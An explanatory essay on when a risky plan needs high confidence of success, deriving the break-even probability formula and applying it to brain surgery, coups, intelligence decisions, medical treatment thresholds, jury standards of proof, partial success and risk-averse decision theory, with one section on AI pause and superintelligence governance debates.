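# When a Risky Strategy Needs High Confidence of Success, and What Its Failure Costs

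## A risky plan, its alternative and the cost of failure

A risky strategy here means a plan that would make things much better if it worked and much worse than before if it failed. Whether to attempt one is an old problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The problem comes up in medicine, war and politics, and lately in arguments about how to develop artificial intelligence. Most people follow the rule of thumb that the worse the failure would be, the surer you should be of success. This rule is sensible in many cases, but it is incomplete, as a decision from neurosurgery shows.

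Some people have a tangle of abnormal blood vessels in the brain, called an arteriovenous malformation (AVM), that has never bled. Successful surgery to remove it ends the threat, but a failed operation can kill the patient or cause the stroke it was meant to prevent. ARUBA, a randomised trial that enrolled 223 adults at 39 sites between 2007 and 2013, compared preventive treatment with medical management alone. According to the review *Untangling the Modern Treatment Paradigm for Unruptured Brain Arteriovenous Malformations*, the investigators stopped the trial early, after a mean follow-up of 33.3 months. The risk of death or symptomatic stroke was 30.7% among patients assigned to preventive treatment and 10.1% among those assigned to medical management alone. At five years, the figures were 35.3% and 13.6%.

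The **default** is what happens if nobody attempts the plan, which here means leaving the AVM alone. Its value is B. *Microsurgical Resection of Unruptured Brain Arteriovenous Malformations*, a report from a single surgical centre, gives a bleeding risk of 2.1% to 4.12% per year and about 29% over twenty years, with published death rates after a bleed ranging from 12% to 66.7%. A patient who refuses surgery therefore also takes a risk, and B has to average over the futures in which the AVM bleeds and those in which it never does.

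**Success**, S, is the value of life with the AVM gone and no damage from removing it. **Failure**, F, is the value of the outcome if the operation causes a stroke or death. The **gain**, G, is S minus B, or what success adds to the default. The **loss**, L, is B minus F, or what failure takes away from it. Because L is measured from B, a patient whose surgeon describes only how bad a stroke would be knows F but not L. G is large for a woman of 25 with decades of bleeding risk ahead of her, but close to zero for a man of 85, who will probably die of something else before his AVM bleeds.

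This is also why ARUBA didn't settle the matter for every patient. Only 19% of those in the treatment group had their AVM surgically removed, although microsurgery is the first-line therapy for the less risky grades of AVM. Treatment also does most of its harm at the start, while the harm from leaving the AVM in place is spread over decades, so even five years is a short time to compare them. The trial is good evidence against treating that mixture of patients with that mixture of methods, but much weaker evidence about treating a small, accessible AVM in a young adult.

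Conspirators weighing a coup face a similar choice, but one where the default is easier to misjudge. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded. This rate needs careful interpretation because they counted a coup as successful if the plotters held power for seven days, which is surely less than most plotters want, and excluded plots that never became open attempts. The rate therefore covers only people who had already decided to act, many of them presumably because they thought they would probably succeed.

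A failed coup still changes the country. The plotters face prison, exile or death. In *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, Easton and Siverson (2018) hypothesize that a leader who survives an attempt uses the opportunity to purge known and potential rivals. If they are right, failure harms even some people who had no part in the plot and would have kept their posts under the default. A coup can also be a **partial success**, in which some of the plan works, and this can be worse than never having tried. The Soviet plotters of 1991 removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, but within months the union they had wanted to preserve was gone.

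### Four meanings of "high-risk"

People who call a plan "high-risk" may be referring to any of four properties, and a plan can have one without the other three.

The first is *high variance*, meaning that the possible outcomes differ widely. A publisher who pays small advances for first novels runs a high-variance business, since most of the books sell a few hundred copies and one may sell a million. But each failure costs little, the publisher can buy another manuscript next month, and the possible gain is far larger than the loss.

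A *dire failure* is one where F is terrible in itself, whatever it is compared with. Suppose a quarter of the workforce is unemployed in a deep depression, and the government tries a small hiring subsidy that would lower unemployment by one percentage point at best. If the subsidy fails, a quarter of the workforce is still unemployed, which is dire. But trying it made things hardly any worse, and the minister can cancel it.

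An *irreversible failure* is one that nobody can undo, and it can be trivial. Someone who sands down a twenty-dollar table to check the wood underneath can't put the old varnish back, but the table will only end up slightly uglier or somewhat nicer. **Ruin** is the extreme case, a loss after which no further attempt or recovery is possible. Death is ruin for the patient, and human extinction would be ruin for everyone. Nobody can apply the lesson of a ruinous failure afterward, but people can learn other lessons beforehand. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, an essay on whether people could get the control of advanced AI right the first time it counts, cites the moon landing as something hard that people got right on the first try, after practicing where the stakes were lower.

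Finally, a plan may risk a *loss larger than the gain*. A driver who parks for ten minutes without buying a three-dollar ticket stands to save three dollars and risks a fine of sixty. The loss is mild and recoverable, and the spread of outcomes is small for anyone who can afford a car. But the gamble is worth it only if the driver is nearly sure of avoiding the fine, whereas the publisher doesn't need that much confidence. The size of the gain relative to the loss determines the **break-even probability**, the chance of success at which attempting the plan and leaving it alone are equally good.

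When brain surgery fails, the result is dire and irreversible, and for some patients the loss is also larger than the gain from success. People probably conflate the four ideas in ordinary speech because the cases that frighten them tend to involve several at once.

### A high probability and confidence in it

"High confidence of success" can mean that success is likely or that the estimate of its likelihood is reliable. A gambler drawing from a shuffled deck can be entirely confident that his chance of an ace is one in thirteen, but that confidence doesn't make an ace any more likely.

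In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) distinguish probability from confidence. They define probability as an analyst's estimate of the chance that a statement is true, and confidence as the degree to which she believes she has a sound basis for that estimate. Either can be high when the other is low. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning may have studied the race rigorously and found it even, or she may not have looked at it at all. A plan's **success probability**, p, is the chance that the plan works if someone attempts it. How high p is and how far to trust the estimate of it are separate questions.

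They then split confidence into three parts. The first is the reliability of the evidence, which is low when an estimate rests mostly on prior assumptions. A doctor who tells a patient she is unlikely to have a disease only because the disease is rare may well be right, but has less evidence than a doctor who has run the tests. The second is the range of reasonable opinion, or how much well-informed people could disagree. The third is responsiveness to new information, or how much the estimate might change if the analysts kept investigating.

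In spring 2011, President Barack Obama's advisers were judging whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* reports that the lowest estimates were 30% or 40%. By the time Obama ordered the raid, officials had run out of practical ways to learn more, and every week of delay made it more likely that the occupants would notice the surveillance or leave.

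What odds he had in mind is a matter of dispute. In a radio interview with WUSF (2014), Friedman said that Obama had called it a coin flip, and so had implicitly given the most weight to the least credible estimates. *The Point Of Probabilities* rejects that reading, and cites Obama's later complaint that the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty". On either account he went ahead without anything close to certainty. (Bin Laden's presence was also only one of the things that had to be true for the raid to succeed, so p was lower than any given estimate of it.)

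In 2007, by contrast, George W. Bush decided not to strike a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Analysts were virtually certain that it was part of a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the rest of the programme, and the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told Bush that he could offer the judgement only with low confidence. The analysts were surer about al-Kibar, and closer to agreement, than their successors would be about Abbottabad. But the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so little would be lost by continuing to study it.

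Classical decision theory treats a firm 60% and a shaky 60% the same when the choice is to act now or never, because both give the same expected value. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this but argue that confidence still matters for the timing of a decision and for its ethics, since many people think it wrong for a government to impose harm without concrete grounds. They also gave 223 national security professionals short scenarios, such as a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building, and varied each of the three parts of confidence separately. All three influenced how the professionals judged the decisions, though this doesn't establish that they should.

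### Launching, pausing and outrunning rivals

The disputed plans in AI governance have the same parts but put more people at risk. **Superintelligence** is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. One plan is to launch it, which means building such a system and putting it to work for the medicine, science and wealth it might bring, at the risk that its makers lose control of it. Another is a **pause**, a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, by one actor or by agreement among several.

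*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the main alternatives. Barnett and Scher favour building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development on demand, and then using it to halt development worldwide. Alternatively, the United States government could race to build advanced AI first and use its lead to control development everywhere else. Countries could also deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Or governments could continue to leave AI development largely to private companies, which is close to what happens now.

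Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high on this last course and low under the halt. The ratings are their own judgement, and their institute advocates the halt. But if they are even roughly right, the default is very bad, so a failed attempt to change course loses less than one would think. People on the other side can argue the same way from a different default, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does when he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

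These choices became pressing in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that the world lacks the tools to slow it deliberately. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that his company had also delayed training (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

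People disagree about how sure the developers should be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, and objects to treating it as fixed, like the odds in a roll of dice. He wants to slow down, but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, and that the main goal should be to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. But if China refused a deal and kept racing, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing. He therefore seems to accept less than high confidence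 when a rival would otherwise build it first.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. That preference leaves open how large a chance of failure the company would accept. Two people could both endorse it while one demands a 60% chance of success and the other 99.9%. An attempt to pause can fail too. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, one supporter of the July statement warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

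Whether a plan needs high confidence of success before anyone attempts it can't depend only on how terrible failure would be, though that is the usual answer. The driver without a ticket needs near-certainty even though almost nothing is at stake, while a patient who will otherwise die within the month may reasonably choose an operation that will probably kill her.

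## The break-even probability of success

The driver without a ticket and the dying patient need such different levels of confidence because of a short calculation. If someone attempts a plan, it works with probability p and is then worth S, or it fails with probability 1 − p and is then worth F. The expected value of the attempt is the average of the two, each weighted by its probability:

pS + (1 − p)F

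Leaving the plan alone is worth B. Going by expected value, the plan is worth attempting when

pS + (1 − p)F > B

The left side equals F + p(S − F), so the condition becomes p(S − F) > B − F. Dividing both sides by S − F, which is positive because success is better than failure, leaves p on its own. The break-even probability is therefore

p* = (B − F) / (S − F)

The top of this fraction is the loss, L. The bottom is the whole distance from failure up to success, which is the loss plus the gain, so the formula can also be written as

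p* = L / (L + G)

For the driver, B is −3 (the price of the ticket), S is 0 and F is −60 (the fine). Skipping the ticket could lose him 57 or gain him 3, so the break-even probability is 57/(57 + 3), or 95%. He should skip it only if he is at least 95% sure that no warden will come by. A publisher who risks $5,000 on a first novel that would make $500,000 if it succeeded needs only about a 1% chance of success.

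The break-even probability, p*, depends only on where the value of the default falls between the values of failure and success. If it is nine-tenths of the way from failure to success, p* is 90%. Adding the same amount to S, B and F, or multiplying all three by the same positive number, leaves p* unchanged, so nobody has to say what a life or a country is worth in absolute terms to use the formula.

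At the break-even probability p*, the odds of success, p*/(1 − p*), equal the ratio of the loss to the gain.

| Loss divided by gain | Break-even probability | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

Raising the break-even probability from 90% to 99% requires the loss from failure to be 99 times the gain from success instead of 9 times, an elevenfold increase. Someone who demands a 99.9% chance of success before a plan goes ahead is implicitly claiming that failure would take away 999 times as much as success would add. That may be true of some plans, but it is a strong claim, and people who ask for near-certainty seldom defend it.

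People also seem to adjust to this ratio less than they should. In *Wait and See or Take Preventive Action*, Tan and Basten gave students at a Chinese university an imaginary machine that became more likely to break down at every stage. The students could see the current chance of a breakdown. They could pay one unit to end the round safely, or keep the machine running and earn another unit if it survived. A breakdown cost 4, 6 or 10 units, depending on the group. Because stopping also cost one unit, running the machine for one more stage risked an extra loss of 3, 5 or 9 units for a gain of 1. The break-even chance of survival was therefore 75%, 83% or 90%.

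The size of the loss affected the players' choices much less than these figures imply. They tended to stop too early when a breakdown caused a small loss and too late when it caused a large one. They also reacted strongly to how fast the machine was wearing out, which doesn't affect the threshold. Researchers and practitioners who work on machine maintenance behaved much the same way. The stakes were small, so this is only weak evidence about surgery or war, but it suggests that merely feeling that a failure would be "much worse" may not make people demand enough confidence.

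### The same failure against different defaults

Suppose success is worth 100 and failure is worth 0, and only the default changes.

| Default (B) | Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 10% |

The confidence required falls from 90% in the first row to 10% in the last, even though failure is equally bad in both. The 85-year-old man with an AVM belongs near the top of the table or above it, and the patient who will otherwise die within the month belongs near the bottom. The formula also gives sensible results at the extremes. Any chance of success justifies the risk if the default is no better than failure, but no chance is high enough if the default is already as good as success.

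The rule of thumb that a worse failure calls for more confidence is right if nothing else changes. With S at 100 and B at 50, lowering F from 0 to −400 raises the break-even probability from 50% to 90%. In practice, other things also change from one decision to the next, and the rule doesn't account for them.

This gives people a reason to exaggerate how bad or good the default is. Anyone who wants a plan approved can lower the required chance of success, without improving the plan, by persuading others that the present situation is hopeless. In the table's units, lowering B from 50 to 30 reduces the required chance by twenty percentage points. An opponent can raise the required chance just as easily by describing the present as comfortable.

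### When the default is itself a gamble

B has been a single number so far, but the patient who leaves an AVM alone is also gambling. The calculation becomes simpler if every course of action leads in the end to one of the same two outcomes, a good one worth V or a bad one worth W. Let q be the chance of the good outcome by default, s the chance of it if the plan works, and f the chance of it if the plan fails. The default is then worth W + q(V − W). Success is worth W + s(V − W), and failure W + f(V − W). Putting these into the formula for p*, W disappears from the top and the bottom, V − W cancels, and what remains is

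p* = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a struggling company has a 60% chance of surviving the next five years, and a completed merger would raise that to 80%. If the merger falls apart and the company loses only a year of its managers' attention, its chance of survival drops to 50%. The break-even probability is then 0.1/0.3, or 33%. But if the collapse also drives away the best customers and leaves a 30% chance of survival, the break-even probability is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Attempting a merger with an even chance of going through would raise the overall chance of survival to 65% in the first case but lower it to 55% in the second, so it would be worth trying only in the first.

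V and W cancelled, so the threshold doesn't depend on how bad bankruptcy would be. It would be the same if the bad outcome were a mild embarrassment or the extinction of humanity. The bad outcome is possible whatever the company does, and the company's choice affects only how likely it is. When a catastrophe is already possible by default, its severity is not an argument against a plan that might make it less likely.

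This cancelling works only when there are two final outcomes, though, and often there are more. If the owners would also lose their homes when the merger failed, failure would be worse than ordinary bankruptcy, and the calculation would have to include how much worse. Differences in timing can also create more than two outcomes. Dying in surgery at 25 is worse than dying of an untreated AVM at 60, even though the same condition led to both deaths.

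The chance that a plan works is also easy to confuse with the chance that things turn out well. Even if the merger goes through, the company has a 20% chance of going under. An adviser who says "there's a 55% chance we survive if we try this" has already averaged over success and failure. The board should compare that figure with q, the 60% chance of surviving by default. Comparing it with the 33% or 60% chance of success that the merger needs would be a mistake, even where it happens to give the right answer.

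### Partial success and the theory of second best

Many plans can also half work. Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records from paper to computers. If the move succeeds, the result is worth 100. The paper system is worth 60. If the move fails outright and records go missing, the result is worth 0. But the money may run out when half the wards have switched, so that nurses have to search two incomplete systems for every patient, and that is worth only 10. Suppose the chances are 55% for full success, 30% for the half-finished move and 15% for failure. The plan is worth

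0.55 × 100 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.15 × 0 = 58

This is less than 60, so the hospital should keep its paper records. But the plan has an 85% chance of at least partial success, and a manager who counted a half-finished move as a success would compare that 85% with a break-even probability of 60% and wrongly conclude that the move was clearly worthwhile.

With three or more outcomes there is no single break-even probability, because the break-even point depends on how the chances divide. The general rule is to multiply each outcome's value by its chance, add the results, and compare the total with B. The same method can be used to work out how good the partial outcome would have to be for the plan to break even. Here the half-finished move would have to be worth about 17 instead of 10. If the hospital could ensure that a stalled project left each ward with one complete system, paper or computer, this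 might improve the plan more than a better chance of finishing would.

Economists have a theorem showing that getting part of the way to an ideal can make things worse. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster considered an economy that would be at its best if it met several conditions at once, such as every good selling for what it costs to produce one more of it. They showed that if something prevents the economy from meeting one condition, meeting the others is, in general, no longer the best policy. *Theory of Second Best*, an encyclopedia entry, traces the idea to Vilfredo Pareto's work on free trade and protection at the start of the twentieth century.

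In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) gives an example with three goods, X, Y and Z, that matter equally to consumers. The ideal is to tax none of them. If the government can't remove a 10% tax on Y, however, abolishing a tax on Z of up to 9.6% makes people worse off. If the tax on Y is 100%, abolishing any tax on Z of up to 61% does harm. The tax on Y alone leads people to buy too much of the other goods, and a tax on Z shifts some of their spending back. The best tax on Z is about 4.6% in the first case and 26% in the second. If a government tried to abolish a 10% tax on Y and a 5% tax on Z but managed only the second, it would be closer to its ideal, but people would be worse off.

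The theorem doesn't show that partial changes are bad, or that one should leave things alone unless the whole plan can succeed, though people sometimes draw these conclusions. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, had argued that a government too ignorant to find the second-best policy should follow the ideal rule wherever it can. He assumed that the harm grows at an increasing rate as policy moves away from the best setting, so that a wrong guess does more harm than a right one does good. Lipsey replies that this assumption would favour keeping the current policy, whatever it happened to be. He then rejects the assumption because it implies that a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce the welfare of the whole community to zero. Without it, he finds no general presumption for either the ideal rule or the status quo. The effect of a partial change depends on its context, so each case has to be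 examined.

Philosophers have asked how far the result extends beyond taxes. Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation and argues that it applies in many other domains, though with more specific implications than people usually draw. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the theorem concerns quantities that trade off against one another and whose values are not separable, meaning that the value of each depends on the others. It is also about ratios between these quantities, so the best reachable state may still share some features with the ideal. Schwarz thinks it plausible that the best reachable state is the one closest to the ideal when the things in question are valuable in themselves, contribute independently to the total, and are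 always better to have more of. Daoust (2024) accepts that the general lesson matters for norms of belief but finds it unclear how the mathematical model applies to them.

The condition about separable values is the most useful for judging a plan. The hospital's half-finished move does harm because its parts depend on one another. A fast search is little help if the note about a patient's allergy is in a filing cabinet. By contrast, a charity that plans to vaccinate two distant villages and reaches only one has done about half the good it intended. Critics of a partial pause in AI development are in effect claiming that it would be like the hospital's half-finished move. The theorem shows only that this is possible.

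### Treating a patient before the diagnosis is certain

Doctors have had a version of the break-even formula since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for deciding whether to treat someone who may or may not have a disease. The treatment helps people who have it and harms people who don't, for instance through side effects. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set it out, the net benefit is the difference that treatment makes to a sick patient, and the net harm is the difference that it makes to a healthy one. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above

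1 / (1 + benefit/harm)

This is L / (L + G) again, with the harm as the loss and the benefit as the gain, but the default no longer has a single value, because going untreated has different outcomes for sick and healthy patients. The gain is how much better a sick patient does with treatment than without it, and the loss is how much worse a healthy patient does. L / (L + G) still works with these definitions, but (B − F) / (S − F) doesn't, because it allows only one value of B.

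The break-even probability can be surprisingly low. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the threshold is 10%, so the doctor should treat a patient with only a 20% chance of having the disease. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first, which gives two thresholds. The doctor should leave the patient alone below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one.

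Their rule assumes that the treatment works if the diagnosis is right. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) adds the chance that the treatment fails. In the simplest case, the patient gains only if the diagnosis is correct and the treatment works, and suffers the same loss otherwise. The chance of success is then the product of the two probabilities. If the break-even probability is 50%, a 70% chance that the diagnosis is right and a 70% chance that the treatment works are not enough, because their product is 49%. The raid on Abbottabad had the same structure, since bin Laden had to be there and the raid had to work.

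According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors don't use the threshold model widely, partly because its thresholds are often implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. This gap may exist partly because people don't maximise expected utility but instead, for example, try to avoid regret. Djulbegovic and colleagues also think that people have applied the formula to cases where it counts the same risk twice.

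Their example is a patient who has already had a blood clot in a deep vein and may have another. Blood thinners make a second clot less likely but can cause serious bleeding. The second clot is both the "disease" the doctor is trying to predict and the outcome the drug is meant to prevent. If she enters the chance of a second clot in the formula as the probability of disease, and also discounts the drug's benefit by that chance, she counts it twice. They propose assuming the underlying condition is certain and asking how high the risk of another clot without treatment must be to justify the drug. The threshold is then the harm of the drug divided by the proportion of clots it prevents.

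Suppose the drug causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of second clots, and that a bleed is as bad as a clot. The patient should take it if her risk of another clot is above 2.5%. If she minds a bleed twice as much as a clot, the threshold doubles to 5%. The corrected threshold is never higher than the one from the original formula, so some doctors who seemed to treat too readily may have been right to treat. Many guidelines class a five-year risk of recurrence above 30% as high and one of 3% or less as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone arrived at those figures.

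The same mistake is possible with any default that is itself a gamble. If B for an AVM patient already accounts for the chance of a bleed, that chance shouldn't be counted again as a reason to operate.

### How sure a jury should be

The law professor John Kaplan had applied the same reasoning to trials in 1968. A jury that convicts takes a risk, since the defendant may be innocent, and a jury that acquits may be letting a guilty person go. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* give his rule. Let Di be the disutility, or badness, of convicting an innocent person and Dg that of acquitting a guilty one. The jury should convict if the probability of guilt is greater than

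1 / (1 + Dg/Di)

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 1/1.1, or about 91%. In an ordinary civil case, wrongly favouring the plaintiff is roughly as bad as wrongly favouring the defendant, so the threshold is 50%, which matches the usual civil standard that a claim be more likely true than not. Kaplan noted that courts require stronger evidence in some civil cases with higher stakes, such as those involving fraud or loss of citizenship.

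Blackstone's ratio could also be read as a claim about how many mistakes of each kind a court should make. A threshold based on how bad each mistake is does not set those numbers, because they also depend on who is tried and how good the evidence is. Suppose a hundred defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty. A jury with a threshold of 91% will convict them all. On average, it will convict five innocent people and acquit no guilty ones, whereas this reading of the ratio calls for ten guilty people to be acquitted for every innocent person convicted.

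Kaplan didn't want judges to give jurors a figure. Telling them to convict at 99.5% would mean openly accepting one mistake in every 200 convictions at the margin. He also thought the right figure varied with the crime and even with the defendant. He nevertheless approved of keeping a defendant's criminal record from the jury, although jurors might rationally care less about wrongly convicting a repeat offender. But he objected when courts kept jurors from learning that a conviction carried a mandatory minimum sentence, because he thought jurors needed to know how much harm a mistake would do. MIT OpenCourseWare points out that these positions are hard to reconcile.

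In 1970, in *In re Winship*, the United States Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal cases. In a concurring opinion, Justice John Marshall Harlan used Kaplan's approach, crediting him, and explained the standard as a judgement that convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one.

The best-known attack came a year later in *Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971), which illustrates the model by giving convicting the guilty a value of 1, acquitting the innocent 2/3, acquitting the guilty 1/2 and convicting the innocent 0. The loss from a wrongful conviction is then 2/3, the gain from a correct one is 1/2, and the threshold is 4/7, or about 57%. Most people would find that far too low for sending someone to prison. But Tribe objects mainly to the method, because anyone who dislikes the answer could change the numbers.

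His objection is partly moral. He suggests there may be "something intrinsically immoral" in condemning a man while telling oneself that a one-in-twenty chance of his innocence is acceptable, though he doesn't insist on this. His more considered claim is that a court which announced such a figure would damage something valuable. Everyone knows that courts convict some innocent people, but Tribe sees a great difference between jurors who try to make no mistakes and fail one time in a hundred, and jurors who are told to aim for one mistake in a hundred. The demand for certainty expresses respect for the accused, even if nobody can fully meet it.

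Tribe also argues that the model is a poor guide on its own terms. Jurors would set the standard of proof for the person in front of them, which could lead them to treat similar defendants unequally. They may also hope that the accused is guilty, because otherwise an innocent man has been through a trial and a criminal is still free, and that hope could distort both how they read the evidence and how much of it they demand. And the model leaves out facts relevant to setting a standard, such as how many innocent people come to trial and whether a stricter standard would lead to more crime. Tribe thinks a lawmaker would do better to ask what percentage of the guilty and of the innocent each set of trial rules would convict, and to choose among the possible combinations, say 80% of the guilty along with 1.2% of the innocent. But he finds even this "far from satisfactory", because some of the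 values at stake are hard to put into numbers.

Later writers have nonetheless returned to the calculation. In *Burden of Proof*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow asks how strict the standard should be if its purpose is to promote social welfare, and notes how little earlier scholarship had addressed this. Treating the standard as a rule for the whole legal system answers Tribe's complaint about leaving it to jurors case by case. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) define the criminal standard as the one that minimises the total expected social cost, as people subjectively judge it, of false convictions and false acquittals. Courts have mostly resisted such definitions, and Pi and colleagues describe them as insisting that nobody should define reasonable doubt at all.

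For *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, state and federal trial judges across the United States translated six legal standards, including proof beyond a reasonable doubt, into percentages. This shows that judges can put numbers on the standards, but it doesn't answer Tribe's moral objection, which was about what would happen if a court stated the number aloud. A better reply to him is that a threshold exists even if the court refuses to name it. A jury that convicts on strong but imperfect evidence has accepted some risk of punishing an innocent person, and a legal system that never discusses how much risk is acceptable may accept too much.

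One of Tribe's criticisms still holds despite this reply, and it applies well beyond courtrooms. The formula gives each outcome the same value whatever the probability was when someone decided to act. Tribe thinks convicting an innocent man is worse if his guilt seemed barely more likely than not than if it seemed virtually certain. If he is right, the loss depends on p, and there may be no single threshold above which conviction is always the better choice. Similarly, a surgeon who operates with a 40% chance of success and loses the patient may also lose the trust of future patients, even if 40% was above the break-even probability. That loss of trust is a consequence of failure, so F has to include it before anyone calculates p*.

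## When to demand more or less than the break-even probability

A plan with S at 100, B at 50 and F at 0 has a break-even probability of 50%. Yet many sensible people would refuse to stake everything they own on odds slightly better than a coin toss. Decision theorists have two main explanations for why refusing might be reasonable.

### Risk aversion about outcomes and about probabilities

The usual explanation is that each extra unit matters less than the one before. Suppose a woman's satisfaction equals the square root of her money in thousands of dollars. Then $100,000 is worth 10 to her, $50,000 is worth about 7.07, and $0 is worth 0. She should attempt the plan only if 10p is more than 7.07, so p must be above about 71%. L / (L + G) still gives the right answer if she measures the loss (7.07) and the gain (2.93) in satisfaction instead of dollars. But if S, B and F already measure how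 good the outcomes are for her, taking their square roots would count this effect twice.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks this leaves something out. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that a person also needs an attitude to risk, separate from how much she values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is. To evaluate a gamble, she starts from the worst outcome, since she is sure to do at least that well. She then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting it. With only success and failure to consider, the plan is worth

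F + r(p)(S − F)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a quarter of the weight of a certain improvement. The plan in the example is then worth 100p², which exceeds 50 when p is above 71%, the same threshold as before. Using p² instead of p raises a break-even probability of 90% to 95%, and one of 10% to 32%.

In Buchak's example, a job at a start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, compared with 4 for a dull but stable job. With the risk function r(p) = p², the value of the start-up job falls to 3.10. A cautious person would therefore take the stable job even if she valued every outcome as a bolder person did.

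Square-root utility and Buchak's theory agree on 71% only because failure is worth zero. If the same woman had another million dollars in the bank, S would be 1,100, B would be 1,050 and F would be 1,000. The square-root curve is nearly straight between those values, so her threshold would fall to 51%. Under Buchak's theory it would stay at 71%, because the probabilities are the same as before. *On Risk and Rationality* (2014) cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin as a motive for theories like Buchak's. Someone who refused modest bets at every level of wealth, only because their utility function was curved, would also have to refuse extremely favourable large bets. Curvature alone therefore probably can't explain ordinary caution.

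The theories also disagree about a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, which Briggs discusses in a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*. With Allais's percentages, the first choice is between an OK prize for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of the OK prize, a 10% chance of a good one and a 1% chance of a bad one. The second choice is between an 11% chance of the OK prize and a 10% chance of the good one, with the bad prize otherwise. Many people take the certain prize in the first choice and the chance of the good prize in the second. No assignment of utilities makes both preferences fit expected utility theory. With r(p) = p², both make sense if the bad prize is worth 0, the OK prize 1 and the good prize between 1.21 and 2.99.

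The main objection to Buchak's theory is that it can lead people to pass up something better. Suppose the good prize is worth 2, and a follower of the theory must choose between the certain prize and the gamble. Before she chooses, someone offers her a dollar to learn whether she is in the 89% of cases where both options bring the OK prize. If she learns she isn't, she will prefer the gamble, which then gives her ten chances in eleven of the good prize. She foresees that accepting the dollar means ending up with the gamble, which at this point she likes less than the certain prize, so she turns down the dollar. Briggs considers this irrational, because the follower could have taken the dollar, ignored what she learned and chosen the certain prize, which would have left her a dollar better off whatever happened.

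In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that the answer depends on what one takes a person to be. If the woman is a series of selves who each make their own decisions, no single self could have chosen that plan, because an earlier self can't bind a later one. The selves are like two people who each act sensibly but do worse than if they had cooperated, which is unfortunate but not irrational. If she is one agent over time, she can take the dollar and stick to her plan. Buchak concedes that her theory is unacceptable to anyone who thinks both that people should treat their later choices as fixed and that the result is irrational.

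Sticking to the plan seems the better answer for an individual. Sticking to it is harder for a government, because later governments may not feel bound by it. A cautious government could therefore have an incentive not to study a risk.

Richard Pettigrew objects that Buchak's theory leads cautious people to value bets less accurately. A cautious follower of the theory values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 25, while an expected-utility maximiser values it at 50. If each values one such bet on heads and another on tails, the cautious person's squared errors add up to 6,250 however the coin lands, compared with 5,000 for the maximiser. Buchak answers that an act's value ranks it against the alternatives and isn't a forecast of how it will turn out, and that a cautious person cares more about being right when things go badly.

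Other critics doubt that the theory captures caution properly. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that it struggles to explain the preferences it was designed for once one applies it to a person's whole situation, as they think one must. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) objects that the theory allows someone to be indifferent between two options yet dislike leaving the choice to chance. In the running example, attempting the plan with a 71% chance of success and leaving it alone are both worth 50 under r(p) = p², but tossing a coin to decide between them is worth only about 43.

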